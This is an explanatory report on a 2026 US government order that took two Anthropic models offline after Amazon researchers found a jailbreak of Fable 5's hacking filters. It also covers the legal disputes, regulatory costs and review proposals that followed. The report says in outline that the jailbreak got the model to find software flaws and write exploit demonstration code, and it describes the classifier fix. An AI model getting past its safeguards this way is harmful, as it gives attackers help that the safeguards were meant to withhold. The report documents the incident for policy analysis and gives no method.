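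## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, a company found one weakness in one AI model, and about a day later the US government responded with an order that kept Anthropic's two most capable models offline for almost three weeks. It is the clearest case so far of US officials forcing a company to withdraw an AI model on national security grounds, though most of the evidence behind the order is still not public.

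### From a finding at Amazon to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

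Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of a quarrel over Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable came out, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls.

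That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, documented a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested telling Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy did so that day and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other developers'. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. What they reported is not public.

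Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

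The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. Lutnick evidently intended the shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

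### What changed before the models returned

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many specialists think such safeguards are impossible for any current model.

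The eventual settlement required less. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model. It also blocks more harmless coding work than before. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, which led to further fixes.

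For future models, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may have mattered as much as the classifier, because the classifier deals with one technique and Anthropic itself expects people to find others.

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide it without a licence to organizations on an approved list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

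On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Mythos 5 remained unavailable to the public, as it had been before the order. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for it, but was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

### What is known about the danger

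The legal ground in Lutnick's letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but Lutnick did not describe what such a service would do with them. Nolan (2026) also lists unauthorized Chinese access among the reported motives in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

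By the end of June, Anthropic had confirmed that the jailbreak worked. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If that is right, an attacker could have got the same help with these tasks from other models.

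Anthropic ran that comparison itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, so outside confirmation matters. Some came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. The 80 experts who signed the open letter also sided with Anthropic, but they may not have seen the evidence.

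The government's evidence is harder to assess. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but it is unclear from this whether the tests came before the order, and the results are not public. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless other agencies had information that CAISI's researchers lacked.

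The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. Anthropic emphasized how little the jailbreak had produced. Officials were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more completely, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Showing that Haiku could do the same task would not address that worry, because Haiku has no dangerous abilities that a larger failure could expose.

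Anthropic replied that it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak could therefore get past the filters without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic believes this one did. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. The published accounts don't show whether variations on Amazon's technique could produce more serious help, which outsiders would need to know to settle the dispute.

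The shutdown is good evidence of how worried officials were, but the episode is weak evidence of weapons risk. It confirms that a company's strongest safeguards can have a gap that outsiders find within days. There is no public evidence that anyone used this gap in an attack. The dispute was about hacking, so it has no bearing on whether AI helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

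### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The act lets the Commerce Department control the export of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. One section allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

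Information can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in Ohio shows controlled drawings of a jet engine to an Indian engineer in the United States on a work visa, the law treats this as if the company had sent the drawings to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how an export rule could apply to foreigners inside the United States. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term includes foreign companies.

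But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, as when the engineer in Ohio sees the drawings. A person using Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's model on a server and gets an answer back, without ever seeing the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release of the model. If Anthropic's foreign engineers handle the parameters directly, however, that probably is a release.

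The department's past guidance also counts against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

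The government has two possible answers. The first is that if a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies, a technique called distillation, giving access begins to resemble handing the model over. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second answer, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's replies could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. However, Lutnick's order restricted the models, not particular replies.

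The order's worldwide reach is another problem. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, including those in allied countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

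Lawyers disagreed about how a court would rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The critics seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary users, because the government treats the chance of copying a model as if it were the model itself.

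No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its product. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A future commerce secretary could therefore issue a similar order with no court ruling for or against it.

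### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before release.

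OpenAI agreed, and the next day it offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress recounts that by July 8 the administration had given what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch.

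OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). That is formally correct, since OpenAI received a request with no threat of penalties. But OpenAI was responding while its main competitor's best models were offline by order of the same government. The administration cited general security concerns, and no public report identified a particular flaw in GPT-5.6 like the one Amazon had found in Fable 5.

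### Emergency, retaliation or licensing

Supporters of the order see it as a justified emergency step. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. An emergency power is most useful before anyone is certain of the danger, and a temporary shutdown is easier to undo than a successful attack on a bank. In the commentary *The Anthropic episode*, law professor Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though it may also have been misguided or disproportionate.

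The problem with the order is its breadth and speed. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, by the company's account, to respond to a finding at most a few days old. They also cut off Mythos 5, which vetted organizations were using to repair their own software. Cutting it off would make sense if officials were mainly worried about who those organizations were, as the earlier dispute over the Korean company suggests, but in that case the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). In a quick review, officials might have checked whether weaker models could do what the finding described.

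Other critics suspect retaliation. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use, and officials had publicly insulted Amodei. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, objects that within 24 hours of "a corporate complaint", the government disabled a model it had cleared before launch. In August Judge Rita Lin indirectly gave this suspicion some support when she ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful and that invoking national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling was about the Commerce Department's order.

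There is also evidence against retaliation as the main motive. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors and went to Bessent, who had worked to repair relations with the company. David Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved", and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to hold back a model. Hostility may have made officials quicker to disbelieve Anthropic, but the public record doesn't establish that they invented or exaggerated the danger to punish the company.

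The third charge is that the administration created a licensing system without a law. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, disclaims any mandatory licensing. Yet by early July, two companies had waited for officials to agree before putting their best models on general sale. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

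This is the best supported of the three charges, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if officials were right about the danger, they could still have been deciding, model by model, what companies could sell. But "regime" may overstate how settled the arrangement was. A licensing system normally has a clear procedure and a deadline for decisions. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but in early July sources told Axios that a clear process for approving future models, with timelines, still had to be worked out.

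### Remedies that critics propose

Few of the critics oppose all government power over AI models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

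In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency to review the security of frontier models. Congress would give it emergency powers designed for AI, adequate funding and protections against capture by industry or politicians. Allied governments could eventually recognize its findings. Rasser responds to the common fear of capture by pointing out that in June one company's unvalidated claim led to action against another, and no institution existed to check the claim.

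The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow court challenges and possibly let Congress vote to overturn the decision. Court review might have had little effect on a shutdown this short, since Legion's case ended before any ruling. Disclosure could work faster. If officials had been required to disclose their findings within a few days, Anthropic and outside experts could have tested them while the models were still offline.

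Some changes wouldn't need Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern, so that every developer can tell whether its models have them. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do (essentially its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A government could use such a scale to choose between asking for a fix and ordering a shutdown, if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

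The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need patching and that this one was no national security crisis. That is reasonable for a bypass that adds nothing to what an attacker can already do, but it would be a poor rule for a universal jailbreak of a model that can break into well-defended networks. In June, officials had no agreed way to judge a weakness found after launch, and no remedy stronger than a phone call but short of a worldwide ban. More testing before release would not have closed this gap, since government testers had already examined Fable 5.

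## What officials say regulation would cost in innovation

The June order kept Anthropic's best models offline for almost three weeks, the kind of loss that opponents of regulation had long predicted. Officials who argue against new rules say that falling behind China is the greater security risk. They also say that compliance slows releases and protects the largest companies from competition, and that developers can respond to dangers faster than a regulator can. Researchers have studied these claims much less than they have studied whether AI helps people make weapons.

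### The race with China

In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President Vance wanted to talk about "AI opportunity" before "AI safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off" (reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). The speech was a rebuke to Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times (*JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). Europe's AI law covers many ordinary uses, such as software that sorts job applications, so an objection to it doesn't automatically apply to a narrow test for weapons risk.

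The White House made a similar argument in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy, told agencies to look for federal rules that hinder AI, and discouraged them from sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for government evaluations of national security risks, so the administration evidently thought some testing was compatible with winning the AI race.

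Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on June 23, 2026, that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). He ranked this above safety and job losses, and said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. Yet when he spoke, his own administration had ordered Anthropic's two models offline, and they had been down for eleven days. In practice, officials had decided that at least one danger justified holding back the country's leading developer.

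Some officials argue that a US rule would bind only American developers. If it slowed them enough for Chinese developers to overtake them, China's military and hackers would have better tools than Americans had to defend themselves. This is a serious argument because losing the lead could do more harm than one misused model.

The argument is weakest in its claim that regulation would make the US lose its lead in AI. A 30-day review delays the sale of a finished model, but the developer can still use that model to build the next one, and the government can use it too. The company loses some revenue that would have paid for chips and researchers, but that is much less serious than losing the lead. The argument is much stronger against a moratorium on training.

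David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries about public pessimism as well as rules. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race and cited research on how optimism about AI varies between countries, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Public hostility could make it harder to build data centres. But differences in optimism don't show that safety rules cause pessimism, and a visible disaster might cause more of it.

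### Compliance costs and large companies

Sacks has also accused Anthropic for more than a year of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for state laws that were damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". Vance had hinted at the same motive in Paris, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

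Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a few companies in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes how Sacks thinks this would happen in AI. Anthropic would frighten the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with, and startups and open-source developers would drop out.

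A review that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $20 million in staff, security and legal work. That is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require.

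Research on Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, gives this worry some support. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the law drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's store and halved the rate of new releases. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. However, the privacy law applied to almost anyone with an app or a website. A rule limited to the most capable AI models would exempt most startups, because few can afford to train one. It would still burden a young company trying to build such a model, and a developer that gives its model away would have no sales to pay for compliance.

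Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy about both Sacks, who came to the White House from technology investing, and Anthropic, which spends billions on the technology it says it fears. Anthropic might profit from a rule, and its opponents from having none, but that doesn't determine whether the rule is worth its cost.

A common reply, which appears in the headline of the Fortune article, is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines do, for example. Their success shows that safety rules need not ruin an industry, but it doesn't show how much the rules cost or which companies never started because of them.

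### Letting developers police themselves

Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that it was up to developers to make their products safe, and said of the public alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he wanted to discipline the companies through product liability instead of an approval process. Under product liability, a company compensates people injured by its defective products.

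Liability spares companies from waiting for permission and officials from having to predict which models will prove dangerous. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and victims of an attack would have to show that a model's help was decisive, even though a criminal chose to commit the crime and may have used other tools. The European Union's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026, so European courts may eventually provide some evidence of how well liability works.

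The claim that companies adapt quickly has better support. Within three weeks, Anthropic trained a filter against the jailbreak found at Amazon, whereas Congress has debated AI for years without passing a law on frontier models. But Anthropic was working under a government order that kept its models offline.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro without an American order to do so. It released the model on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

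Moonshot seems to have stayed competitive despite the choice. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This shows that a developer can reduce a dangerous skill somewhat and still compete, though one company's experience can't show that safety measures generally have little effect on competitiveness. It also shows the limits of self-policing, because Moonshot alone decided how much of the skill to leave in, and anyone who downloads the model can try to train it back to full strength.

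In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow its most advanced work. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Bessent in October about executives who want regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down". Sacks had made the same point to Altman and Amodei. It is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of disaster while rushing to build the technology that could cause it. But if only one company slows down, the public still faces its competitors' models. A rule covering all American companies would solve that problem among them, but it would not slow Chinese companies.

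### What Trump said between September and November

Trump sounded most hostile to regulation in mid-September 2026, when he was calling warnings of AI doom a hoax. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Two days later Sacks sided with him, portraying the alarm as a political ploy and suggesting that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set it off, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

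By November Trump was more conciliatory. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but he didn't want rules to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on November 19, he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

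His tone changed more than his position. He never defined the guardrails he would accept, and each time he returned to winning or to the danger of holding the industry back. Even in the September post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That fits a part of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) that tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution places almost no burden on honest developers, but it comes after the attack and does little to stop hackers in countries that won't extradite them.

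Trump also told CBS, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions. Beijing introduced a major set of AI rules in 2021. Trump mainly objects to rules on what American developers may build and sell, and his administration supports some other regulation of AI. The November chip rule, issued days before the Shenzhen speech, requires data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get US licences.

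### From 90 days to 30

In May 2026 officials weighed security against speed in a draft executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a covered frontier model before the developer released it to trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

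The White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks then lobbied against the order overnight, and Trump cancelled the ceremony. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said publicly that he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the country's lead over China. He did so even though much of his political movement favours AI regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

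On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main changes were a cut from 90 days to 30 and a new role for the commerce secretary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the earlier version's collapse to industry complaints of overregulation.

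The order doesn't explain the choice of 30 days, which looks like a compromise between 14 and 90. There is a reasonable defence of it, though, because testing for hacking skill can be quick. American and British testers published results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Active Site's laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 30. Because the order covers only hacking, the cut probably did little damage to the testing itself, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

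The order drew criticism from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought an open-ended order could give officials new ways to control AI, including what models may say.

Giving officials 30 days of access to a model also doesn't necessarily delay its release by 30 days. If they test it while the developer is still doing its own final checks, the release might be delayed by a week or not at all. Even 90 days of access might have delayed releases less than the companies feared, provided they could have handed over a nearly finished model early enough.

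### What reviews have cost so far

Two American releases give some indication of the actual delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*), 13 days later than Altman had planned. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

Both cases come from one chaotic month, and neither tested a settled rule. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, and the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the delay hurt OpenAI's customers or what harm the changes prevented.

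OpenAI cooperated with the arrangement but objected to it. At the launch, it wrote that it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. That forecast is plausible, since a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep a second supplier.

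Government intervention hasn't clearly deterred investors. Anthropic, the company it hurt most, went public in November in a record $81.3 billion listing, according to Business Standard. It might have raised even more without the June order, but investors probably wouldn't have paid so much if they had expected officials to keep its best models off the market. Share prices are also weak evidence about startups, which would suffer the most damage according to the capture argument.

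Much of the industry's anger was about unpredictability. Executives who had supported Trump's deregulation agenda were calling the ad hoc controls worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report relayed in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company interventions without clear rules. The testing framework that might have supplied those rules was still secret in mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

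These harms to innovation are real, but a law with a clear threshold and a deadline might reduce them. An official who cites the events of June as evidence against regulation is describing the harm from unpredictable intervention, which the administration carried out while opposing regulation.

### How much of the lead a delay would use up

CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, results for Kimi K3 showed strong general ability but much weaker hacking. In October, Bessent said that Chinese models could be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but came without guardrails. He didn't say what the percentages measured, so they can't be converted into a lag in months. A model that gets 90% of the frontier model's score on a mathematics test might be unable to do any of the hardest hacking tasks.

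Even with a reliable estimate of the American lead, the effect of a delay depends on what work stops during it. Suppose the lead is eight months and every American model waits 30 days before release, while work on the next model continues. The lead in released models then falls to seven months and stays there, because the delays don't accumulate.

Suppose that each review also stops work on the next model, and that a developer goes through four reviews a year. The developer then loses about four months of work annually, and if Chinese developers keep their pace, the eight-month lead is gone in two years. Officials who warn that regulation would lose the race are implicitly assuming reviews of this second kind, but the review in Executive Order 14409 is much closer to the first kind, which lets work on the next model continue.

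America's lead over China also has to help against the danger in question. It may help a great deal in cyber defence, where the side with the better model can find and fix flaws first. It helps less in preventing a biological attack, because a terrorist who gets help from an American model is just as dangerous whether or not America is ahead.

### Whether US rules could slow China

Some supporters of regulation respond to the race argument by saying that slowing American AI development could slow China's too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of an unnamed analysis, argues that Chinese progress depends on American progress because Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, attributes this reliance to China's shortage of computing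 power. An estimate quoted in the summary puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's. The analysis compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

The comparison is partly right. Chinese developers can't copy a model without access to it, so a delayed release also delays distillation. But unlike a water skier, Chinese companies can also advance on their own, through original research. If American developers stopped for a year, Chinese ones would probably keep advancing, but more slowly. The comparison is a better argument for account checks and security rules, which wouldn't slow American research, than for a general slowdown.

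Accidents could also cost the industry more than precautions do. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. If a few more months of testing had prevented the accident, they would have cost little by comparison. But Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding, so the losses fell mostly on the careless company. It is uncertain whether an AI disaster would hurt one developer or all of them, but a government that took two models offline over a jailbreak would probably respond to a deadly attack with much broader restrictions.

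### When a 30-day wait pays for itself

The expected-harm formula can be extended to compare a wait with its cost. A wait is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of a serious attack × damage from that attack > cost of the wait

The break-even damage is the cost of waiting divided by how much waiting reduces the chance of an attack. Waiting is worth its cost only if the attack would do at least that much damage.

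All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model would bring its users and developer $20 million a day in benefits, so a 30-day delay loses $600 million. During the delay, testers find some weaknesses and the developer fixes them, which lowers the chance that the model contributes to a serious attack from 2% to 1.5%. The delay is worthwhile if a serious attack would do more than $120 billion in damage, which is $600 million divided by the 0.005 reduction in probability.

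If rivals don't wait, the developer may lose customers for good, which might add $300 million to the cost. Attackers can also use the rivals' models, so the wait prevents less harm. If the wait lowers the chance of an attack by only 0.2 percentage points, the break-even damage rises to $450 billion ($900 million divided by 0.002).

The same calculation can include the China argument. Suppose that losing the lead to China would cost the United States $10 trillion, and that the wait raises the chance of losing it by 1 in 10,000. That adds $1 billion to the expected cost of the wait.

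| Invented case | Cost of the wait | Fall in the chance of an attack | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits 30 days | $600 million | 0.5 points | $120 billion |
| Everyone waits, but 20 of the days overlap with the developer's own testing | $200 million | 0.5 points | $40 billion |
| Rivals don't wait | $900 million | 0.2 points | $450 billion |
| Rivals don't wait, and the wait also puts the lead over China at risk | $1.9 billion | 0.2 points | $950 billion |
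| Everyone waits another 60 days, for 90 in total | $1.2 billion more | 0.1 points more | $1.2 trillion |

The last row shows how an official could defend a 30-day review over a 90-day one. If testers find most of the problems in the first month, the next two months add twice as much delay as the first and prevent much less. The official would need evidence about how quickly testers find problems, which the government could collect from its own reviews.

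When customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic is worse off but the country loses little, whereas a move to Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is a national loss. A rule that binds every American developer therefore harms the country less than an order against one of them, as long as Chinese models aren't good enough to attract the same customers.

The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. That is below every break-even figure in the table, so a delay with these costs would make sense only if it prevented much worse cyberattacks or reduced the chance of one like NotPetya by more than the example assumes.

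The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If waiting for a review of biological risks made such a pandemic less likely by one chance in 10,000, the wait would be worth $1.6 billion, more than its $600 million cost. If rivals didn't wait and this eliminated 60% of the benefit, the wait would be worth $640 million but cost $900 million. Whether a review is worth its cost could therefore depend on whether every capable developer takes part.

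## How laws and proposals define a dangerous capability

Some AI models warrant a review but most don't, so a law has to define which models it covers. A legal trigger is the fact that brings a model under a rule. American laws and bills use four kinds: the computing power used to train a model, its performance on tests, an incident, and harm above a set size. Each kind requires different evidence, and some of that evidence exists only after something has gone wrong.

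### Four kinds of trigger

Computing power is the easiest to check. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

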